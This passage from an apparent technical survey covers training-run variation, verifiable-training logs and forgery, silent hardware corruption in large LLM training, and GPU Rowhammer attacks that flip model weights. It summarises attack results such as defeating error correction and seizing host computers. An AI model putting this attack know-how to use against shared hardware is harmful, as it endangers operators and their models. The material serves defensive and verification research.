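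In language models, the seed affected how strongly a model relied on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, making 100 models. When the task was to rate how similar two sentences are, scores on the standard test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between a model's ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

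Jordan's later measurements agree with this work. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated true standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary images but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Variation between runs is therefore harmless for average accuracy under familiar conditions, but underspecification becomes a problem when conditions change. Safety guarantees often concern unfamiliar conditions, so similar test scores are poor evidence that a guarantee for one network also holds for its successor.

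### Fifty language models

Few groups can afford to pre-train a language model many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run used the same text but a different seed for the starting weights and the order of the data.

Average scores developed similarly in nearly all runs, but individual answers varied. Agreement between seeds on two sets of science questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5 per cent.

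In two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, the loss jumped during training and the final scores were more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Statistics of the weights showed warning signs long before the scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict these failures reliably, which is too late to save much computation. With only ten runs, the failure rate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 to 56 per cent. These models are small by current standards, and the experiment can't show whether larger ones are more or less stable.

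### How many clean runs are enough

A proof about a trained network remains true of that network, but retraining with the same recipe produces new weights that the proof does not cover. If the two networks classify an image differently, a certificate for the first network's answer is wrong for the second. Such images probably have small margins and are less likely to have certificates, but the certificates for all other images still need to be checked again for the new network.

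When a check is as quick as Murray's, which takes a few milliseconds per image, developers can repeat it for each new network. Other properties need long and expensive tests. A developer may then want evidence about the recipe itself, namely that it rarely produces a model with some defect. Let p be the probability of the defect in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

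p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 20 training runs are all clean, the upper bound on the defect rate is 13.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Even if one run in eight were defective, all 20 would be clean about 7 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. If one run turns out to be defective, the 1 per cent limit requires 473 runs in total. The four smaller sizes in PolyPythias had no outliers in ten runs each, so the upper bound for each size is 25.9 per cent.

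The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which may be false if models share pre-training. D'Amour and colleagues' 100 language models came from only five pre-training runs, and their reliance on stereotypes varied systematically between the five. If pre-training causes a defect, 100 clean models of this kind count as only five clean runs, and the bound is 45 per cent instead of 3 per cent. The runs must also use the same recipe as the future model, so earlier runs don't count if the data set or optimiser changes. The test must detect the defect whenever it is present. Finally, the bound assumes that the seed is chosen at random, but a dishonest supplier could train many models and deliver the worst one.

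Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the variation. When Summers and Dinneen averaged 20 networks at a time, disagreement between two such averages fell to 2.0 per cent, from 10.7 per cent for single networks, but training took 20 times as much computation. Another method needs no extra training. It saves several networks during one run and averages their predictions over cropped and mirrored copies of each test image, which reduced disagreement to 4.6 per cent. Some disagreement remains with both methods, so a proof about one such average still does not apply to another.

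### Did this run produce this model?

A regulator, or a customer who pays someone else to train a model, may need to know whether a claimed training run produced a given model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that the trainer keep a log for this purpose. The log contains checkpoints, which are weights saved at different points in training, and identifies the data used between them. It also includes digital signatures of those data and details such as the step size and the optimiser.

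A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the logged updates and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) expresses the test in one line. If θᵢ is a checkpoint, x̂ᵢ the data used after it and g the training update, a valid log must satisfy

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, x̂ᵢ)) ≤ ε for every i,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and ε is the tolerance.

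The tolerance is necessary because the verifier's machine may round differently from the trainer's. ε must be large enough for the verifier to accept honest trainers, but any excess lets a forger deviate further without being caught. Suppose a log has 1,000 segments and the verifier accepts a distance of 0.001 for each. If honest rounding errors are independent, they partly cancel and add up to about 0.03 at most. A forger can make every deviation point the same way, so that they add up to 1. Shorter segments allow a smaller ε because rounding differences have less time to grow, but they require storing more checkpoints. A model with a billion float32 weights takes 4 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 4 terabytes for 1,000 of them.

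*Proof-of-Learning* also aims to make verification take less computation than training, so the verifier can't replay every segment. By the clean-run formula, a verifier who replays 299 randomly chosen segments and finds no fault can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the segments are faulty. But a forger may need to replace the model only once, and in a log of 10,000 segments, a check of 299 misses a single forged segment 97 per cent of the time.

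### Exact replay and bounds on each operation

A verifier who can reproduce the run bit for bit does not need the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava et al., 2024) makes this possible by having the trainer log rounding decisions, so that an auditor can replay the run exactly on another type of GPU. "Optimistic" means that people accept the trainer's result unless an auditor challenges it.

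Suppose both machines calculate with extra digits and then round to two decimals. The trainer gets 0.12499 and rounds down to 0.12, while the auditor gets 0.12501 and would round up to 0.13. If the log records that the trainer rounded down, the auditor does the same, and both continue with 0.12 before the tiny difference can grow. The auditor should follow the log only when its own result is close to a midpoint, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could use false entries to steer the weights.

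Exact replay requires more precise arithmetic than the final format needs, storage for a log of rounding directions, and an auditor who repeats the calculation. Storage can be the most demanding of these. Recording whether a number was rounded up or down takes one bit, so if a training step rounds a billion intermediate results, a full log takes 125 megabytes per step, or 12.5 terabytes for 100,000 steps. Recording only the results near a midpoint would take far less. Exact replay lets the auditor test for equality, which leaves a forger almost no way to tamper undetected between two checkpoints.

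*TAO* keeps a tolerance but applies it to each operation. The verifier starts each operation from the inputs that the other party claims, so rounding differences can't build up during the check the way they can over the thousands of steps between two checkpoints. Its measured thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones, and attacks designed to stay within the permitted errors never succeeded against them. This result is encouraging but covers only the attacks tested, and an honest machine that rounds unusually might exceed a measured threshold.

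*TAO* argues that replay and similar approaches are either impractical for real floating-point networks or require trust in the vendor. Exact replay on a different type of GPU answers part of this objection, if the trainer accepts the overhead. For training, exact replay also has an advantage over any check that tolerates small numerical differences. Two runs can pass all of *TAO*'s checks and still produce different networks, because a permitted difference of a single bit may be enough to change the result.

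### Could other data have produced it?

Even an exact replay shows only that the logged data produce the model, and other data might produce it too. For example, suppose a model has one weight and four training examples, whose gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A batch with gradients 1 and 4 and a batch with gradients 2 and 3 both average 2.5, so they produce the same update, and you can't tell from the new weight which batch the trainer used.

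*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calls a training step forgeable if more than one set of examples could have produced the resulting weights. It gives conditions under which a checkpoint is provably unforgeable at that step, and a program can check these conditions efficiently on a real checkpoint. Every checkpoint sampled in the experiments met them.

This is plausible because, in a network with more weights than training examples, the examples' gradients can be linearly independent, which means that no combination of them is zero unless every coefficient is zero. If two different batches had the same average gradient, subtracting one average from the other would give zero with some nonzero coefficients, which independence rules out. The one-weight model doesn't meet this condition, because four numbers can't be linearly independent in one dimension.

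This kind of proof rules out only identical updates, but a verifier with a tolerance also accepts nearly identical ones. A proof of unforgeability therefore suits exact replay better than the original proof-of-learning test. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) offers some protection against near matches. It analyses forged data in audits of machine unlearning (removing a record's influence from a trained model) and concludes that forged batches would need unusual statistical properties that are easy to detect. This helps only if the auditor can see the batches and knows what normal ones look like.

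In a talk on *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta proposes using the test in copyright disputes where artists claim a company trained on their work without permission. A genuine log of unforgeable steps would establish which examples those steps used. But the test needs real checkpoints, so it can't help an artist if the company kept none.

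## Silent data corruption in large training runs

An auditor who replays an honest training run bit for bit may still get a different result, because a chip may have calculated wrongly in either the original run or the replay. Silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error signal, is rare on any single chip. But the largest training runs use more than ten thousand chips for weeks, so at least one chip will probably corrupt the calculation.

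### Why a tested chip can calculate wrongly

In a chip, each signal must get through its part of the circuit before the next clock tick. In binary, 4 + 1 is 0100 + 0001, which involves no carrying. For 7 + 1, or 0111 + 0001, a carry has to pass through three positions before the top bit changes. As an illustration with invented figures, the clock might allow 1 nanosecond and this slowest path might take 0.97. After a year of heavy use, the path might take 1.02 nanoseconds when the chip is hot. The chip would then store the top bit before it changes and return 0000, or 0, for 7 + 1, while still returning 5 for 4 + 1.

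*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) explains that timing faults of this kind may appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds. Other defects hold a bit permanently at 0 or 1, but these do no harm when the correct bit has the same value. A test can try only a small sample of the possible inputs and conditions, so a defective chip can pass.

Two groups working with ByteDance have described chips that silently corrupt data. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced one fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times on the same GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When the researchers rescaled the matrices, the fault appeared only in certain ranges of numbers.

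In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs. Tests before deployment revealed only 25 per cent of the faults. Another 25 per cent appeared within two months, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance. Error-correcting memory and temperature sensors gave no warning.

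### How often it happens

In 2021, engineers at Meta (then Facebook) published *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* and engineers at Google published *Cores That Don't Count*, both about processors that silently corrupted data in their data centres. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the finding that defects in individual devices cause errors at certain loads or temperatures. According to a summary in the *LLMOps database* of ZenML, a software vendor, Meta now finds about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors from cosmic rays.

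Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. These were a small share of all failures, which occurred about every 2.78 hours according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). But the six include only cases in which the run stopped and engineers found the cause.

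More recently, Lei and colleagues ran their detection system, AEGIS, during training jobs on around 10,000 GPUs. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's six interruptions amount to one per 3.5 million, but the hardware differed, and AEGIS looked for errors that would not necessarily stop a run. Most of the 18 incidents set off no alarm in the training software.

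### One flipped bit in bfloat16

If the eight exponent bits of an ordinary bfloat16 number spell the whole number E and its seven stored fraction bits spell F, the number equals

±2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and F is 0. Flipping one of its bits has these effects:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
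| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 |

The last of these changes the number by only 0.0039. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for the exponent. If its bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. For the top bit, j is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 there, so flipping it would make most weights and gradients enormous. Numbers from 1 up to 2 become infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation), and an exact zero becomes 2.

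Large runs train many copies of a model on different examples and average their gradients. Averaging over 1,000 copies divides an error in one copy by 1,000, but an error of 1.7 × 10³⁸ is still 1.7 × 10³⁵ afterwards. Most training programs also clip the averaged gradient to a fixed maximum length. Suppose the maximum is 1, the true gradient has length 1, and a fault turns one of its entries into 1,000. Clipping divides every entry by about 1,000, so the step changes almost nothing except the weight whose gradient entry was corrupted.

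If a fault makes the gradient's length infinite, clipping multiplies the gradient by zero. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that one faulty chip could therefore waste a whole step's work on thousands of others. The optimiser would still move the weights, using only momentum from earlier steps. Without clipping, the Adam optimiser's running average of squared gradients can become infinite, which permanently stops the affected weights from changing.

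### Training on fifteen faulty machines

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had kept out of service because they failed tests for silent corruption. Some had developed the fault during use. The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and ran the same training job on both. They used a compiler that fixes the order of operations. All 15 healthy machines then gave identical results, so any difference on a faulty machine came from its hardware.

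The researchers first compared the outputs of each attention and feed-forward block, the two main parts of a Transformer layer, on a faulty machine and a healthy one. After each comparison they overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy ones to stop errors spreading. Twelve of the 15 faulty machines made errors. Machine 11 got 2.9 per cent of its attention outputs wrong in the forward pass. Machine 15 made errors in only one of the four kinds of calculation, at a rate of about 7 in 10¹⁵. Errors often came in bursts, and some were huge. In one calculation on machine 9, the wrong values were off by an average of more than 10¹² times the correct value.

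The second test let errors build up over one optimiser step, compared the gradients and then reset the weights to the healthy values. The model had about 8 billion weights and trained for 2,500 steps. In the worst step on machine 11, the norm of the gradient error was 5.1 per cent of the norm of the true gradient. The median worst-step error across the 15 machines was 0.8 per cent.

In the third test, the researchers did not correct the errors. The loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to that on the healthy one, but the weights drifted apart. Machine 13 matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450, then diverged quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the faults only start the divergence, and that the shape of the loss determines how fast it grows. This fits Summers and Dinneen's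 finding that changing one weight by one bit leads to a different network.

A network can differ without being worse. To test the effect on usefulness, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model Mistral 7B on every machine, using six sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which a model's prediction differed from that of the model trained on a healthy machine. One column is for a healthy machine that received the data in a different order.

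| Task | Healthy machine, other data order | Faulty machines |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 6.70 | 0 to 6.23, and one at 100 |
| MathQA | 56.75 | 0 to 42.24 |
| ScienceQA | 14.57 | 0 to 21.49 |
| OpenbookQA | 18.70 | 0 to 17.40 |
| BoolQ | 5.26 | 0 to 4.10 |
| RACE | 9.95 | 0 to 6.95, and one at 100 |

Both failures happened on machine 6, whose models answered no question correctly on those two tasks. On CosmosQA, its loss jumped near the end of training. The loss on machines 4 and 7 also jumped on that task, but earlier, and their models recovered. Machines 2 and 12 matched the healthy machine's predictions on all six tasks. Apart from the two failures, the faults usually changed no more predictions than changing the data order did. ScienceQA is an exception, though the comparison is weak because it uses only one alternative order.

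The experiment probably overstates the effect of one faulty machine in a large run, because that machine did all of the training. It may also understate some risks, because the 2,500 steps were a small part of a normal training run and tests had already identified the machines. Measuring also reduced the number of errors, because copying values between machines gave the chips less to do. Machine 14, which rarely made errors in the first test, made them at every step in the second. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty production hardware, reports that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

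### Faults injected on purpose

Researchers can't choose when or where a defective chip makes an error, so most experiments introduce errors into healthy hardware. To study permanent defects, Tyagi and colleagues simulated the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU with one bit stuck at a time and collected over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then ran 7,664 training runs of two GPT-2 models, with one of 16 GPUs reproducing the patterns that the chip's own checks would miss. The chance of an error in any one training step ranged from 0.001 to 1.

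They judged the finished models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower is better, and fault-free training reached 28.54. The table gives the percentage of the smaller model's runs that had each outcome. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72.3 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
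| bfloat16 | 66.8 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| FP8 | 57.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 |

*LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because the runs that finish vary least, even though FP8 crashes most often. FP8 has an advantage for anyone who relies on the finished model, since a crash is obvious and damage to a model may not be. The paper attributes the crashes to the narrower range of formats with fewer bits, but that explanation can't apply to bfloat16, which has a much wider range than float16.

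At fault rates up to 0.01, perplexity was indistinguishable from normal. With an error in every step, the median float16 run still had an almost normal perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5 per cent had a perplexity of 192.4 or more. In some bfloat16 runs, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Such models did worse than fault-free ones on two language tests, which perplexity alone would not have predicted. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, because training averages the gradients over all 16 GPUs and momentum smooths them further.

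Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix-multiplication instructions while a GPU was training a small language model. Only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the loss. Errors were far more harmful in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, than in the forward pass. In one sensitive calculation, errors in every step made the loss after 1,000 steps 7.38 instead of 4.30. With errors in one step out of ten, the loss was 4.77, and with errors in one step out of a thousand, it was still 4.30.

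*TrainSDC* compares faults in different parts of the Transformer. To compute attention, a model gives each position in the text a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to calculate a weight for each position, then uses those weights to average the values. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1 per cent of the training steps of two small models. Faults in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Faults in values caused larger jumps in the loss, which mostly faded.

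Query and key faults are hard to see because they change the attention weights but not the values, and a weighted average always lies within the range of the values. Suppose two positions have values 1 and 3 and weights 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 1.2. If a fault in a key swaps the weights, the output becomes 2.8, which is wrong but looks ordinary. A fault that changes the value 3 to 10³⁰ gives an output of about 10²⁹, which is easy to notice. The swapped weights still affect the gradients, and therefore later updates.

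### How far injected faults resemble real ones

Real defects corrupt bits in regular patterns rather than at random. In circuit simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, one stuck bit in a matrix unit corrupted small square patches of the output, always in the same bit position, while a defect in fast on-chip memory corrupted a whole row. Xia and colleagues instead flipped four random bits in each of up to 100,000 numbers. This is a severe stress test, but a real defect is unlikely to cause such errors.

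Injected faults also differ from real ones in frequency. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the calculations that had exposed their defective GPUs, some GPUs made an error every time and others about once in a hundred million attempts. Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that their injection rates exceed those in large production runs. Injection also ignores how errors depend on heat and load, unless the researchers model this separately.

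Studies that inject faults may also put them in the wrong place. Altenbernd and colleagues injected errors only into matrix multiplication because it takes up most of the computing time, but Zheng and colleagues found that the units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the matrix units. Injection studies are therefore most useful for explaining how an error spreads. Results from faulty machines are better evidence of how often errors occur and how serious they are in practice, despite the small number of machines.

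### What corruption does to a theorem about training

Theorems about training assume that each update follows the stated rule. With a hardware error eₖ in the gradient, the actual update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(∇J(θₖ) + eₖ).

Assuming that eₖ is always zero is unrealistic for a large run. Llama 3's training had six known cases of corruption in 54 days. If corruption occurs at random at that rate, the chance that a run of that size and length has none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent. The assumption is reasonable for small experiments, because at the rate AEGIS found, the chance of any incident on eight GPUs running for one day is about 0.01 per cent.

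The version of the descent lemma that allows for a gradient error eₖ guarantees a decrease proportional to ‖∇J‖² − ‖eₖ‖², so small errors weaken it only slightly. If eₖ were never longer than 5.1 per cent of the gradient, the largest ratio that Ma and colleagues measured, the guaranteed decrease would shrink by only 0.26 per cent. But they measured that ratio on 15 machines, and nothing in the hardware enforces it. A single flip of a top exponent bit can make the error exceed any useful limit.

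A theorem that holds from any starting point can be applied again from the corrupted weights, even after a large error. If faults are a week apart, it can cover each week separately, but it doesn't show how much progress each fault destroys. A theorem about which solution training reaches from a given start can't be reapplied this way, because the fault has changed the start. Corruption can also break privacy guarantees. In DP-SGD, a bit flip after clipping can push the norm of an example's gradient above the limit used to set the noise level.

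A training run may break a theorem's conditions without visibly affecting the loss curve. Machine 10 repeatedly corrupted its calculations, but the errors were not visible in its loss. The weights it produced differed from those the stated procedure would have produced.

### Screening and replay

Screening machines before and between jobs does not slow training, but it misses many defects. Lei and colleagues report that the standard diagnostic programs have a detection rate of about 70 per cent and can take over eight hours to identify one faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective devices. Both groups worked with ByteDance, so their figures probably differ because they used different tests or selected different GPUs. Passing a test is weak evidence that a machine will calculate correctly throughout a long run, because tests miss many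 defects on either estimate and 40 per cent of faults appear only after about a year.

Zheng and colleagues therefore replay the actual training job. Their system, SDCHunter, gives two copies of the model the same batch and looks for the first difference between them. This requires deterministic training, which did not measurably slow their jobs. SDCHunter has dealt with 40 incidents, but it starts only after engineers or software detect a problem, so it would not have helped with machine 10.

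### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum tests a matrix product during training without repeating it. Let

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], so that AB = [19 22; 43 50],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these gives 41 and 93, which are also the row sums of AB. If a chip returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 and the error is exposed. For two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 17 million.

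Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues used one based on a worst-case rounding bound. In float32, the check regularly raised alarms on only one of their faulty machines. In bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines, because the bound is not valid for sums of 4,096 terms at that precision. They suggest that the check may have missed faults because the errors were smaller than the tolerance, occurred outside the matrix products, or became rarer when the extra work changed the load on the chip.

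AEGIS avoids the rounding problem by using the higher precision in which GPUs add up matrix products internally. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit for bit. Many programs save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass, so AEGIS also checks that the two versions match. It caused a slowdown of 0.86 per cent. After it was deployed, other methods found only one more case of corruption, although those methods also miss faults.

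### Selective recomputation

The detector of Altenbernd and colleagues looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates. Let R be the size of the largest update to any group of weights, measured as a root mean square, and μ its typical change from one step to the next. The program raises an alarm when the change in R exceeds

μ / (0.05 √ΔG),

where ΔG is the increase in the length of the gradient. If that length rises by 100, twice the typical change in R is enough. After an alarm, the program repeats the step. In tests with three model sizes, injected faults cost 30 to 40 steps of progress each, and repeating the steps restored the normal loss. Detection slowed training by about 1 per cent in these tests, but by 11 to 12 per cent when Xia and colleagues tried the method on other models. A slow drift with no sudden jump would go undetected.

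In the forward pass, TrainSDC calculates all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results, because faults there are hard to detect later. It also compares the size of other values across GPUs. In the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, which scales every gradient by the same factor, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. Without scaling, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has a 0 in the exponent bit worth 16, so flipping that bit turns about a millionth into 1/16. Scaled to 2⁻⁵, the same gradient has a 1 there, so the flip makes it smaller and the update loses at most one tiny gradient.

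The slowdown was 1.65 per cent for a Llama model with a billion weights and 6.76 per cent for a smaller Qwen model. With injected faults, the final loss stayed within 0.0007 of fault-free training. On its own, the size check caught only 17 of 48 small faults in the Llama model and 7 of 48 in the Qwen model. All these tests used transient faults and turned injection off for the repeated steps. If a defective GPU makes the same error every time, repeating the calculation on that GPU won't reveal the error, because the two results will match.

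### Full duplication and a comparison

Running the whole job on two sets of machines and comparing every result would expose almost any fault in a single chip, including a permanent one, but it needs about twice the hardware. Xia and colleagues mention a 2026 system, SpareTrain, that duplicates the calculation with less overhead by using idle time and work that training already repeats.

Ma and colleagues propose a compromise in which one spare copy of the model repeats the work of a different copy at each step. With 100 copies, this takes 1 per cent more hardware and checks each copy once in 100 steps. It would take about 100 steps to detect a GPU that makes an error in every step, and about 100,000 steps to detect one that makes an error once in every thousand.

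| Defence | What it covers | Reported or estimated cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Faults that appear under test conditions | Hours of testing per GPU | 30 to over 60% of faulty GPUs |
| AEGIS | Selected calculations, including matrix products and attention | 0.86% slower | Operations without a check |
| Alarm on update size | Sudden harmful updates | 1 to 12% slower | Slow drift |
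| TrainSDC | Queries and keys directly, the rest indirectly | 1.65 to 6.76% slower | Errors that repeat identically, many small faults |
| One spare copy | One copy of the model per step | 1% more hardware with 100 copies | Rare errors |
| Full duplication | Nearly all faults in a single chip | About twice the hardware | Mistakes common to both runs |

AEGIS has the strongest evidence for everyday use because it found real faults in production with little overhead. The alarm on update size and TrainSDC are designed to protect the loss, which is enough for a developer who wants a good model. But a normal loss is not enough for a theorem that requires every update to be exact. Of these defences, only full duplication on separate machines checks every update.

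## Bit flips from neighbouring memory, radiation and electromagnetic interference

A robustness certificate covers one particular set of weights, but those weights can change in memory after verification. The proof still holds for the weights in the file, but the machine is running a different network. These changes can be accidental, caused by radiation, or deliberately caused by another program on the same machine.

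### Memory that disturbs its neighbours

Graphics cards keep a network's weights in DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory restores it at least 30 times a second. Every time the memory opens one row of cells, nearby rows lose a little extra charge. If a program opens the same row many thousands of times before the next refresh, a bit in a nearby row can flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data that it has no permission to write.

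Researchers had studied Rowhammer in the memory of ordinary processors since 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a graphics card, the Nvidia A6000, which uses GDDR6 memory. The paper reports 8 flips across 4 banks, or sections of memory, which together hold about half a gigabyte. The weakest cells flipped after a nearby row was opened about 12,300 times. There were no flips on an A100, a server card that uses HBM memory instead, or on a laptop card.

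They then tested how single bit flips affected five image classifiers stored in float16, with error correction switched off and two users sharing the card. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Bit flipped in one weight | ResNet-50 | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.26 | 71.26 |
| Top exponent bit, first memory cell | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Top exponent bit, second memory cell | 0.02 | 0.09 |
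| Lowest fraction bit | 80.24 | 71.24 |
| A higher fraction bit | 80.24 | 71.24 |

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so guessing would achieve 0.1 per cent accuracy. Each figure is the worst of 50 attempts, each with the flip in a different weight. But on average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 per cent of a network's accuracy. None of the flips that Lin and colleagues found lined up with the top exponent bit of a float32 weight, so networks in that format were not seriously damaged. They expected a longer search to find such a flip.

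### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising customers to enable error-correcting memory. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that the advice covered seven product families. All eight flips were single-bit errors, which this kind of memory corrects.

Three more attacks followed in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* covers two of them and reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs tested were vulnerable. The third, GPUBreach, gave an ordinary program complete control of the host computer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption* (2026). An attacker with that much control can replace the entire model instead of flipping bits in individual weights. Error correction still stopped all three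 attacks.

It did not stop the next one. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, made public in August, compare their flip rates with those of the earlier attacks, all with error correction off:

| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |
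| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |

The number of flips matters because the error correction on these cards repairs one flip per block, apparently of 16 bytes, but detects two without repairing them. If n flips land at random among W blocks, about n²/(2W) blocks receive two. With GPUHammer's 8 flips among 33.6 million blocks, the chance of even one double flip is below one in a million. On the A5000, GPUThor produced about 94,400 flips among 16.8 million blocks, for which the formula gives about 265 double flips. The actual count was 306, so the flips fell almost at random, and double flips occurred mainly because there were so many flips. There were also two triple flips, which the error correction can mistake for a single flip and "repair" wrongly. Across all four cards, there were 387 double flips.

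These counts come from tests with error correction off. The researchers could switch it on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a provider that didn't offer the option, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that the attack defeated error correction on all four. On the A6000, about a day of testing per bank produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it mishandled without reporting. A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card, but the shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, during which programs can still use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used both types of error to gain control of the host computer, although the detected ones were enough only on hosts with weaker protection against the card.

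They found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. The HBM result matters for large language models, which mostly run on server GPUs with HBM. However, recent HBM corrects errors inside the memory chip, which can hide flips from testers, so the result does not prove that these GPUs are safe.

### Defending the weights

Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. The company still recommends error correction but no longer as a complete defence, according to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to operators of shared research computers. Operators should combine error correction with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can reach. They should also watch for corrected errors and unexpected resets. On the A6000, error correction slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and takes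 up about 6.5 per cent of the memory.

Operators can monitor the card's count of corrected errors, but Lin and colleagues found that it becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Operators can also watch for the card replacing a faulty memory row with a spare, but the card does this only after detecting an error it cannot correct, so a silent error triggers no replacement. Not sharing a card with strangers removes an attacker's easiest route to the weights, though a malicious program that the owner runs can still do damage. A lasting fix requires new memory chips that count how often each row opens, or error correction that can handle several flips in a block.

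An operator can also test whether the verified weights are still in memory. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever any bit of the file does. The operator records the hash of the weights when the verifier issues its certificate and recomputes it from memory at intervals. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, reading all 14 gigabytes takes about 18 milliseconds at the A6000's full memory speed, and computing the hash takes longer. A match shows that the proof applies to the weights in memory at the moment of the check. Flips between checks can still affect answers, and an attacker who controls the host can falsify the check itself.

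### Particles from the sky

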